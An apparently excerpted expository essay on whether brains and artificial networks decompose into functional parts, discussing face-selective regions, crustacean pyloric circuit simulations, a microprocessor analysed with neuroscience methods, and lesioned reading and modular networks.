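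- *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating any of four face-selective regions in one patient reduced face selectivity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. The influence ran both forwards and backwards along the temporal lobe.

Stimulating the FFA may therefore be enough to evoke a face only because the rest of the network responds. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, found that stimulation changed how faces looked mainly when it was on the right side of the brain, although both sides contain face-selective tissue.

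Brain damage has produced a double dissociation between face and object recognition, which stimulation has not. People with prosopagnosia have great difficulty recognizing faces, but some of them recognize objects fairly well. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) described a man, C.K., who struggled to recognize objects after a head injury but recognized upright faces normally. His case makes it unlikely that prosopagnosia impairs face recognition only because faces are harder to recognize than objects. Together, these cases are good evidence that face and object recognition can change separately. They are weaker evidence of where in the brain each happens, since injuries rarely follow the borders of a functional region.

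### Position, size and other information in the same neurons

Even if the visual system identifies faces separately from other objects, recordings from single neurons suggest that it doesn't separate identification from everything else it does with an object. Issa and DiCarlo (2012) studied the earliest of the monkey face patches and found that showing a monkey a single eye was enough to activate nearly all of the patch's face-selective cells. Such a cell passes the standard test for face selectivity, but its response alone can't be used to tell one person from another, or perhaps even a face from an isolated eye.

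Face-selective neurons also respond to things that are not faces. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* measured selectivity as the difference between the responses to faces and to other images, divided by their sum. The average in one monkey's middle face patch was 0.63, which means the neurons responded to other images about 23 percent as strongly as to faces. They also responded when another object was where a face ought to be, such as above a body, so they use context, which experiments on core recognition try to remove.

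Vinken and colleagues (2023) found a pattern in the weaker responses. They recorded from neurons in and around face patches while monkeys looked at hundreds of objects, and a neuron's responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Networks trained to categorize objects in general captured this relationship, but colour and simple measures of shape did not. Vinken and colleagues concluded that a "face cell" responds to a broad combination of visual features that are abundant in faces. On this view, a face patch is a physical cluster of neurons that respond to similar features, but the label "face" only approximately describes what they compute.

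Hong and colleagues (2016) used weighted sums of neurons' responses to estimate properties such as an object's position, size and pose. The estimates were better from IT than from earlier areas such as V4 for every property they measured, including position. If the ventral stream extracted identity by discarding everything else, these properties should have become harder to estimate from V4 to IT.

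Two imaginary neurons show how one group of cells can carry both kinds of information. Let f be 1 for a face and 0 for a car, and let p be the object's position in degrees to the right of centre. The firing rates are

neuron 1 = 20 + 10·f + 2·p

neuron 2 = 20 + 10·f − 2·p

A face 3 degrees to the right makes the two neurons fire at rates of 36 and 24. Adding the rates, subtracting 40 and dividing by 20 gives f = 1. Subtracting the second rate from the first and dividing by 4 gives p = 3. Identity and position are in different directions of the neurons' joint activity, like the sum and difference of two coupled parts. Some vision models similarly keep an image's content and style in separate subspaces. But if an experimenter silences neuron 1, the same calculations give incorrect values for both, f = −0.8 and p = −6.

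Hong's result is therefore compatible with describing identity separately, and even with changing it separately by acting on the right combination of neurons. It counts against the idea that the ventral stream represents only identity, but it doesn't show that monkeys use IT to judge position, because they might rely on the dorsal stream instead.

### A network that separated faces from objects

Researchers can use artificial networks to study why a visual system would treat faces separately. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognize 1,714 people's faces and 423 categories of object. The two tasks shared every layer up to the output, and the design reserved no units for either. Networks trained on only one task performed poorly on the other, so features that suit objects don't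 automatically suit faces.

To look for separation between face and object recognition, the team removed each filter in a layer in turn and measured the damage to each task. A filter is a group of units that detect the same feature at different positions. They then removed either the 20 percent of filters that mattered most for faces or the 20 percent that mattered most for objects. In the later layers, removing the face filters mainly impaired face recognition, and removing the object filters mainly impaired object recognition. The early layers showed much less separation.

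This double dissociation supports separate modifiability and, in a limited sense, localization. The two sets of filters are real parts of the network, but the researchers picked them by their effects, and they need not be next to each other. Both sets also depend on the same early layers. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* quotes Kanwisher's conclusion that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The network shows that training can produce such a separation without an innate face mechanism, but not that the separation in the brain arose this way.

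The removals are important because selectivity alone would have been poor evidence. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found units that preferred faces to 15 other classes of image in a network that had randomly shuffled weights and had never learned to recognize anything.

Later work extends the result to networks trained without labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) used a network that learned only to tell views of one image from views of other images. Zeroing its face-selective units impaired recognition of different categories than zeroing its scene-selective units did. This network doesn't name objects, so testing recognition required adding a classifier that does. The deficits therefore depend partly on how that classifier used the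 units.

Face recognition can also depend on what else a network learns, even with this kind of separation. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied the tendency to see faces in things like electrical sockets. Networks' representations of such images were closer to those in human brains when training included object categorization than when it included only faces.

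### Networks trained on distance and position

Researchers often defend the view that the ventral stream is for identification by pointing out that networks trained to categorize objects predict its activity well. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, tested whether the categorization training is responsible for the match. They generated up to 100 million images, each showing one of 548 objects in a random position and pose against a random background. Some networks learned to classify the object into one of 117 categories. Others learned to estimate only the object's distance, position or rotation.

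The team scored each network by how well its internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT to new images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were close:

| What the network learned | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance only (one output) | 0.399 |
| Object category (117 outputs) | 0.412 |
| All spatial and category tasks | 0.411 |
| Categories of natural photographs | 0.430 |

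A network never trained to classify objects thus predicted the ventral stream about as well as one trained to classify 117 kinds of object. The networks also resembled each other internally until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

One reason seems to be that networks learn about properties they don't have to output. Xie and colleagues trained networks on spatial tasks with images from either a single category or many categories. Training on many categories made an object's category easier to read out from the middle layers, though the networks never received category labels. This makes sense for rotation, because the team measured it from a standard view of each object, and a network needs some information about the object to judge how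 far it has turned. The same thing happened for position, which is more surprising. Networks trained on categories also learned more about position when position varied, but they discarded some of this information in their last two layers.

The averages may hide a difference in IT, the area that matters most here, because V1 contributes equally to the score. On five further sets of IT data, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than the category-trained ones on two and better on one. They also predicted monkeys' behaviour less well, but that test involved only categorization. The scores come mainly from regression, which combines a network's units in whatever proportions best fit the recordings, so two networks can score equally well even if they organize the same information differently.

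Xie's result therefore shows that a good match to neural activity is weak evidence that the ventral stream is for a particular task, whether estimating distance or, in the earlier results, naming objects. A network's score also can't establish separate modifiability, because researchers don't intervene on the brain to obtain it. The missing experiment is to disturb IT while monkeys report both the identity and the position of the same objects, and see whether each report can change without the other.

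## Two systems whose wiring is known, a crustacean nerve circuit and a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of the monkey visual system, but two much smaller systems suggest that such a diagram would not settle the disagreements about its parts. Physiologists know how the neurons connect in a small circuit that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, yet they still argue about whether such circuits divide into parts with separate functions. Two researchers also applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram, and the methods mostly failed to reveal how its designers had organized it.

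### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of a crustacean's stomach. Its faster rhythm, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters and moves food through the rear of the stomach. A slower one, the gastric mill rhythm, moves the teeth that grind the food. The ganglion suits experiments because physiologists can recognize the same neurons from one animal to the next, and its rhythms are regular enough that changes are easy to detect.

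Four types of neuron produce the basic pyloric rhythm. The anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons are electrically connected and together act as the pacemaker, firing in regular bursts. The single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron bursts next, followed by the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons.

All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory. The followers fire because of rebound, the tendency of some neurons to fire strongly just after inhibition ends. Each burst from the pacemaker silences the LP and PY neurons. When the burst stops, the LP neuron rebounds first and the PY neurons slightly later, and then the pacemaker fires again. The LP neuron and some of the PY neurons also inhibit each other, and the LP neuron inhibits the PD neurons.

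Some neurons take part in more than one rhythm. Weimann and Marder (1994) studied crab neurons that switch between the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms, and concluded that they were full members of both circuits. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991) described a more drastic change in lobsters. When a pair of modulatory neurons fired, neurons from several circuits left their usual rhythms and joined a new one, which seems to drive swallowing. The anatomical connections don't change during such a switch, so a wiring diagram alone can't show which rhythm a neuron belongs to at a given moment.

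### Many settings for one rhythm

A wiring diagram also leaves out the strength of each connection. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined how much the strengths matter by simulating a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons, one for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions had different mixtures of ion channels in their membranes, but each behaved in isolation much as the real neuron can. The circuit had seven synapses. Four of them could take any of five strengths, and the three onto PY could take any of six. The strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron near a fixed voltage. The number of possible circuits is therefore

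5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and the team simulated all of them.

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 percent, the neurons burst in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the cycle period and the length of each burst. A circuit passed if each feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 percent of the total.

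These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

The variety remains under stricter criteria. The team picked three circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others that matched each one to within 10 percent on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied over the whole useful range. The pacemakers, however, differed between the three groups. The pacemaker's own period largely determined the period of the whole rhythm, so this property belongs mainly to one part of the circuit.

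Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced completely different activity when they contained different versions of the neurons. In some the pacemaker was silent, in others the bursts were irregular, and in others PY fired before LP. The team could explain a few of these failures from the synapses. For instance, the AB neuron's synapses act quickly and the PD neurons' slowly, so if LP receives mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast inhibition, PY recovers first and the order reverses. But the team found no obvious explanation for many other circuits, even though it had set every value in them.

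This makes ablation harder to interpret. Suppose LP bursts normally as long as it receives at least 30 units of inhibition, and ignore the difference in speed between the synapses. In one lobster, AB supplies 30 units and PD supplies 3. In another, AB supplies 3 and PD supplies 30. The two rhythms look the same, but blocking the synapse from AB stops LP's burst in the first lobster and has no effect in the second. An experimenter who averaged the two results would report that the synapse contributes half of the burst, which is true of neither animal. Prinz and colleagues note that averaging treats differences between animals as experimental noise, when they may be an essential feature of the nervous system. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such differences "cryptic" and notes that perturbations can reveal them.

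The simulations don't show that lobsters use all of these settings. The model leaves out two types of neuron and treats each of the others as a single compartment. Real circuits must also keep working when hormones and other modulators change their neurons, and Prinz and colleagues accept that this requirement might rule out many of the successful circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is adequate for deciding how real circuits develop.

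However, physiologists have measured severalfold differences between animals in the ion currents of the same identified neuron, so at least some of the variation is real. Later models also reproduce the main result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that in a set of simulated pyloric circuits whose bursts all started and ended in the same order, 7 of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

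### Why a manipulation may not reveal a function

Parker argues from findings like these that nervous systems are generally not "nearly decomposable", because the interactions between their parts are too many and too strong. His main concern is how experimenters infer a neuron's function from the effects of manipulating it. They often call a neuron necessary for a behaviour if silencing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Redundancy undermines the first test, because if a second neuron can take over when the first is silenced, the behaviour survives and the experimenter may conclude that the first neuron had nothing to do with it.

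Compensation has the same effect over longer periods. The symptoms of Parkinson's disease don't appear until about 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in one part of the brain have died, because other changes in the circuit compensate for the loss. If a patient had lost only half of those neurons, the lost half might therefore seem unnecessary. Researchers have also found compensation after ablation in language models.

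Parker illustrates the effects of feedback with a circuit that he and a colleague simulated. A driver neuron excites two output neurons, A and B, and also an inhibitory neuron, which suppresses A. An experimenter records only from A to find out what the inhibitory neuron does. With only these connections, the experiment works, because strengthening the inhibitory neuron makes A less active and removing it makes A more active.

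If A also excites the driver, removing the inhibitory neuron still makes A more active, but strengthening that neuron now makes A oscillate. The extra inhibition quiets A, so A excites the driver less, and the driver excites the inhibitory neuron less. With less inhibition, A becomes active again and excites the inhibitory neuron through the driver, and the cycle repeats.

If A inhibits the driver instead, removing the inhibitory neuron causes the oscillation. A becomes more active and suppresses the driver, which reduces A's excitation. A then quietens, and the driver recovers. B also starts to oscillate, because it depends on the driver. An experimenter who recorded from B would see a strong effect, even though the inhibitory neuron has no connection to B and B plays no part in the behaviour.

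In the last version the inhibitory neuron suppresses both A and B, and B suppresses A. Suppose the driver gives each output neuron 10 units of excitation. The inhibitory neuron takes away 2 units from A and 4 from B, and B takes away half of its own activity from A:

B = 10 − 4 = 6

A = 10 − 2 − 3 = 5

Removing the inhibitory neuron raises B to 10, so B now lowers A's activity by 5 units instead of 3. A's activity is 10 − 5 = 5, the same as before. The experimenter would conclude that the inhibitory neuron has no influence on A, although it inhibits A directly.

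Someone who can see the whole circuit can explain all of these results. If the experimenter in the last example held B at 6 while removing the inhibitory neuron, A would rise from 5 to 7, revealing the 2 units of direct inhibition. But the experimenter would first have to suspect that B matters. Parker doubts that anyone could easily recognize such arrangements in a larger circuit and reports that errors and gaps remain even in small ones after decades of work.

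Adding detail doesn't necessarily help either. Parker describes a model of the pyloric circuit by Greenberg and Manor, with five types of neuron and almost 50 coupled equations. The model reproduced the normal rhythm and showed that the rhythm required an interaction between a potassium current and the weakening of synapses with use. But Greenberg and Manor couldn't work out how the interaction produced the rhythm until they built a simpler model. Parker uses this example to argue against the hope that more data will bring understanding. It also supports simplification, since leaving parts out made the mechanism intelligible.

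### Decomposition as a working strategy

Luiz Pessoa makes a similar case about whole brain regions in *Emergence in the brain, Part I*. He thinks most neuroscientists, including those who use lesion studies and fMRI, assume near-decomposability. They expect to find the function of each region in turn and to explain a mental process by combining those functions.

Pessoa's example is fear extinction, in which an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light learns that the shock no longer follows. Even if neuroscientists studied exactly the regions responsible, they might never work out that the regions together produce extinction if they studied each one in isolation. Pessoa therefore recommends recording from many regions at once and asking what they do together.

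The pyloric circuit shows that studying parts separately can work if researchers also test how each part responds to the inputs it normally receives. Watching the parts undisturbed is not enough. One of the model LP neurons in Prinz's simulations fires steadily when left alone, which gives no sign that it bursts in the circuit. But a brief inhibitory input makes it rebound with a burst that ends without further input. A researcher who has tested each neuron this way and knows the strengths of the synapses can simulate the circuit and reproduce its rhythm. Researchers can rarely list the normal inputs to a region of the human brain, so Pessoa's worry is more serious there.

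Researchers who record from everything at once still need some idea of what to look for in the data. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* describes an earlier book by Pessoa as generally accurate but offering few new insights into the principles of network behaviour or how to quantify it.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson defend a more modest form of decomposition, as a research strategy rather than a claim about how every system works. A researcher guesses how a task divides into smaller operations, looks for parts that perform them, and revises the guess when it fails. Research on language is an example. In 1861, Paul Broca linked articulate speech to one region of the brain. His idea was too simple, but it was definite enough for Carl Wernicke to correct. In 1874, Wernicke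 found that damage to a second region caused a different kind of language problem, and proposed that the two regions made different contributions.

*The heuristic of decomposition and localization* uses Bechtel and Richardson's account to answer critics of brain imaging. It accepts that many imaging studies draw hasty conclusions from thin evidence, but denies that this makes localization as a whole misguided. This defence works only if researchers revise their guesses. Most of the danger comes from failures that look like clean results, because they give researchers no reason to look further. In Parker's last circuit, for example, an experimenter who found no effect of the inhibitory neuron would have no reason to keep investigating.

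### Functions that depend on context

Silberstein and Chemero take a stronger position than Parker. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, they argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some successful explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. These explanations rely on the dynamics of the whole system or the overall pattern of its connections.

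Daniel Burnston replies in *Getting over Atomism* that arguments of this kind refute only one version of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist holds that researchers can say what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and can then explain the system from those functions. Atomism allows a part to depend on background conditions. For example, a muscle fibre can't move a hand unless it receives nerve signals and is attached to the hand. On this view, changing those conditions should only stop the fibre from doing its job, not give it a different one.

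Burnston's alternative is contextualism, on which a part's function can change with the context. He considers the brain decomposable if researchers can specify what each part does within a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways across contexts. This fits the switching neurons of the stomatogastric ganglion well. A physiologist can say when such a neuron fires and which other neurons it affects during both the pyloric rhythm and the gastric mill rhythm, although the answer differs between the two.

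Burnston's own examples come from the cortex, starting with MT, an area that textbooks describe as processing visual motion. About 94 percent of its neurons also respond selectively to depth, and stimulating them can change a monkey's judgements of depth. MT can't be split into a motion area and a depth area because the same neurons do both, and Burnston concludes that it has more than one function. However, MT's responses to motion and depth are statistically independent, so it could carry both kinds of information at once, as neurons in IT seem to do with an object's identity and position. Two operations would then share the same neurons without either depending on a change of context.

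His main case study concerns the rhythms in a region's local field potential, the summed electrical activity of thousands of neurons. Canolty and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain. The experimenters had placed the electrode so that the same neurons would contribute to both tasks. The timing of each neuron's spikes was related to the beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles per second). This relationship differed between the tasks but was consistent whenever the monkeys repeated a task.

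A neuron might, for example, fire mostly at the peaks of the rhythm during reaching and mostly at the troughs during cursor control. A region that responded only to spikes at the peaks would then receive the neuron's signal during reaching but not during cursor control. Burnston calls this multiplexing, by analogy with radio, where a receiver picks out one signal by its carrier frequency. Multiplexing would let the same neurons have different effects without any change in their connections.

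The case study then moves from single regions to networks, since critics could reply that something outside the motor cortex must switch it from one task to the other. Siegel and colleagues asked people to judge which way a pattern of dots was moving and then, after a delay, press a button. During the delay, beta rhythms in the frontal and parietal cortex became more synchronized. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether people would be right, but not which direction they would choose. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these regions hold the visual evidence during the delay and link it to the movement, which is a different job from detecting motion or preparing to press the button.

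In another set of experiments, people drove around a virtual town, picking up a passenger at one store and dropping them off at another. Later they answered questions about either which stores were close together or the order in which they had visited them. Watrous and colleagues found that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, synchronized with the frontal and parietal cortex during both types of question, at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. The medial temporal lobe was the best-connected region in both cases. Frontal regions were better connected for questions about order, and parietal regions for questions about distance.

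This is a useful reply to Silberstein and Chemero. Watrous and colleagues proposed different jobs for different regions using measures of the whole network, the kind of evidence that is supposed to replace decomposition. But most of the evidence is correlational. Burnston cites experiments in which disrupting the synchrony between two regions impaired memory in rats and decisions in people. These show that synchrony matters, but not that it switches a region from one function to another. Canolty's experiment can also be described more simply, with the motor cortex issuing commands in both tasks and the experimenters changing what the commands were connected to.

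Contextualism also answers only part of Parker's argument. It explains how a neuron's role can change from one rhythm to another, but in Parker's simulations the misleading results occur within a single context, with the wiring and the driver's input held constant. Knowing the circuit's state wouldn't help an experimenter who removes the inhibitory neuron and sees no change in A. The two positions are otherwise closer than their conclusions suggest, because Parker also accepts that researchers can explain such circuits, provided they study the relations between parts rather than expecting each part to have one function.

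### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The disagreement about brains is hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers fully understand. It was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and the Atari video game system used an almost identical version. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The group used this wiring map to build a simulation accurate enough to run games.

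Engineers describe the chip as a set of modules. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other modules on or off. Each register holds a number. The arithmetic logic unit performs addition and other operations on numbers, and the result often goes to a register called the accumulator. Each module consists of smaller ones. The arithmetic logic unit contains adders for single binary digits, an adder consists of logic gates, and a gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would produce a description like this.

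Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They counted a game as lost if the system never drew the game's first picture.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

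(These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors, so one of them is probably slightly wrong.)

Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only one game. These transistors belong to adders and other simple circuits that any program can use, and the chip has no separate parts for different games. But if disabling one transistor stops only one game and disabling another stops only a different game, the pair forms a double dissociation, and a neuroscientist could reasonably infer that the chip has a separate part for each game.

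For example, suppose a fault in one transistor corrupts only sums that carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. If Donkey Kong depends on such a sum before its first picture and the other games don't, the fault stops only Donkey Kong. Another game, or a later stage of the same game, might give a different result. The test ended at the first picture, so the 1,565 transistors that had no effect may matter later.

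Jonas and Kording next looked for selectivity. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with tuning curves like those of neurons in the visual cortex. Yet none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the transistor's activity changed between stages of the game.

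The wiring diagram was only slightly more informative. An algorithm grouped the transistors around three of the registers according to their connections. One group contained transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. These groups do differ in function, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reveal little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

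Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for influences between regions of the chip. They averaged the activity within each region, as a field potential does for a region of the brain, and applied a method called Granger causality. In this method, region X influences region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Some of the results were right and others were wrong:

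| Result of the analysis | Is it true of the chip? |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits (which record facts about the last result) | Yes |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Yes |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other during Donkey Kong | No |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers during Pitfall | No |

Even the correct results depended partly on prior knowledge, because the researchers had placed their recording sites over modules they already knew about. A neuroscientist without a map of the modules might have averaged across half of the decoder and half of a register.

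An analysis of all the transistors together did better in that it recovered some variables that matter to the chip. Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to six patterns and found that some closely followed the clock, while another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But these findings don't explain how the processor performs a computation such as adding two numbers.

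### Why the analyses missed the modules

One reason is that all three games need the decoder, the registers and the arithmetic logic unit, so comparing games can't separate these modules. Sternberg's test of separate modifiability would require, for example, one program that varies the number of additions while the use of memory stays the same, and another that does the reverse. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. They used games because neuroscientists can't usually find a behaviour that engages only one operation of the brain.

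The size of the lesions also mattered. An adder is made of many transistors, and breaking one shows only that something has gone wrong. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing larger pieces might have separated some functions more clearly, but they insist that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it. They also note that a researcher who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for one.

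The study is therefore a stronger warning about using these methods to study complicated behaviours than about the methods themselves. Someone who lesioned the same transistors while running well-chosen programs might have learned a lot. Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive and claim that researchers often use them the same way on brains.

How far the warning applies to brains depends on how similar they are to the microprocessor. Jonas and Kording point out that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, that brains do far more in parallel, and that evolution doesn't design things the way a team of engineers does. They argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, predictable and completely accessible.

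This is less convincing for the lesions. All three games stop in 44 percent of cases when a single transistor is forced on, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without obvious harm. The lesion results are more relevant to small nervous systems such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, in which losing one neuron can noticeably change behaviour.

Parker cites the chip study to support his case against reductive methods, but he also rejects the integrated circuit as a model for living cells. Many enzymes, for example, act on several substances or do jobs unrelated to their usual reactions, and gene expression is partly random. If neurons and brain regions are similarly flexible, the chip may be the wrong kind of test, because its parts have fixed functions that a good enough method could discover.

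### Fixed parts and changing roles

Atomism is true of the chip as long as researchers choose the right parts. An adder adds whether the chip is running Donkey Kong or Pitfall, and an engineer could remove it, test it alone and predict what it will do in the chip.

Physiologists have already identified the neurons of the stomatogastric ganglion and can silence them one at a time. Studying simpler behaviours would not help much, since few are simpler than a three-phase rhythm. Assigning functions is still difficult because a neuron that switches between rhythms has no single role across them, and because the effect of a synapse depends on the strengths of the others. Researchers therefore need to know which rhythm a neuron is taking part in when they silence it, and to examine animals individually before averaging their results.

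Some properties held across many settings in Prinz's simulations, such as the pacemaker's control of the period and the weakness of the synapse from LP to PY. Someone who had studied only one of the 452,516 successful circuits could have measured both properties, but could not have known that they were more general than the circuit's other properties.

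## Networks trained on several tasks

Like the microprocessor, trained networks can show double dissociations without a separate part for each task. David Plaut gave the classic demonstration in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) by damaging a network that had learned to read.

### Lesions to a reading network

Plaut was modelling deep dyslexia, a disorder that can follow brain damage and causes errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient with the disorder read concrete words better than abstract ones. Another, CAV, read 55 percent of abstract words correctly and did worse with concrete ones. On the standard reasoning, this contrast would mean that the brain has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

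Plaut's network had no such modules. It converted a word's spelling into a pattern of semantic features, such as "has legs" or "made of wood". Feedforward connections carried activity from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections then pulled an imperfect pattern towards the meaning of a word the network knew. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so, as *Commentary on Thomas* explains, they could use the recurrent connections more effectively and depended less on the feedforward ones. Damage to the feedforward connections mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly impaired concrete words.

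Suppose, for example, that the network reads a word correctly if its meaning receives at least 11 units of support. A concrete word gets 6 units from the feedforward connections and 8 from the recurrent ones, while an abstract word gets 12 and 2. Halving the feedforward support leaves the concrete word with 11 units and the abstract word with 8, so the network misreads only the abstract word. Halving the recurrent support leaves them with 10 and 13, so it misreads only the concrete word. (In a real network, the recurrent support would also depend on the feedforward input.) The two lesions produce a double dissociation even though both words use both sets of connections.

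Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that Plaut's result was less of a challenge to the standard reasoning than it seemed. He and Nick Chater had damaged fully distributed networks, which have no separate components for different items. They found only single dissociations unless the networks were so small that individual neurons acted as modules. Bullinaria considers Plaut's result consistent with this and attributes the apparent conflict mostly to terminology.

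The two sets of connections in Plaut's network have different functions, since one produces an approximate meaning and the other completes it. The double dissociation therefore correctly indicates two separable processes. But it doesn't show what those processes do, and a neuropsychologist who knew only the two patients' scores would probably have mislabeled them.

This reply doesn't cover another of Plaut's findings, that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for the same result in a simpler network, with two sets of connections and no intermediate layer. They trained it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words from ten random starting points. They then made ten copies of each trained network and removed between 10 and 80 percent of one set of connections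 at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. Removing feedforward connections usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level some networks showed the opposite. Removing recurrent connections produced selective deficits only for concrete words.

The exceptions are weak evidence for double dissociations within one set of connections, because random damage makes the scores vary. If a lesion impairs abstract words more than concrete words by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, about 16 of 100 networks will show the opposite pattern by chance. A researcher who picked one network with each pattern would have a double dissociation, even though the lesions differed only in which connections were randomly removed. Studies of single patients have the same problem, because researchers are more likely to write up unusual cases.

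Bullinaria describes a different problem, in which two tasks can appear doubly dissociated because they depend on one resource in different ways. Suppose mild damage reduces performance to 60 percent on task 1 and 90 percent on task 2, while severe damage reduces it to 30 percent on task 1 and 10 percent on task 2. The mildly damaged patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the severely damaged patient does the reverse. A convincing double dissociation needs each patient to outperform the other on one task, but here the severely damaged patient does worse on both.

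### Two modules and the connections between them

Plaut started with a double dissociation and asked whether it had to come from modules. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman started with the modules instead in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). They built a network with two obvious structural modules and measured whether training gave them different functions.

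The first experiment used two modules, each a recurrent network of 25 units, with every unit in a module connected to every other. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit, and a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction linked the two modules. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The task divided very neatly between the modules, because each could recognize its own digit and needed only one bit about the other, whether it was odd or even.

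Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialization:

- For probing, they trained a new classifier to identify each digit from the activity of one module. A specialized module should reveal its own digit but not the other one.
- For ablation, they trained a classifier on the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and checked which digit the classifier could no longer identify.
- For correlation, they kept one digit the same while the other varied, and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

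They rescaled each measure so that chance gave 0 and a perfect score gave 1. They then calculated a module's specialization by subtracting its score for the other digit from its score for its own. For example, if chance is 10 percent and a probe identifies the module's own digit 95 percent of the time and the other digit 55 percent of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50, and the specialization is 0.44.

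They measured structural modularity with a standard index called Q, which compares the connections within modules to the number expected if the network were wired at random. For two modules of equal size,

Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

so Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. If p is 0.1, Q is 0.41. Researchers would usually call such a network very modular, but all three measures found only weak specialization at this level. Specialization rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum.

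*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gave more exact thresholds. Its modules had 100 units each, and its measures were slightly different. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. The third measure, based on which module contained the weights that mattered most for recognizing each digit, rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

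The likely reason is that training rewards only correct answers. The modules need to send just one bit between them to solve the task, but when they have many connections, training doesn't discourage them from sending more. Information about each digit then spreads to the module that doesn't need it.

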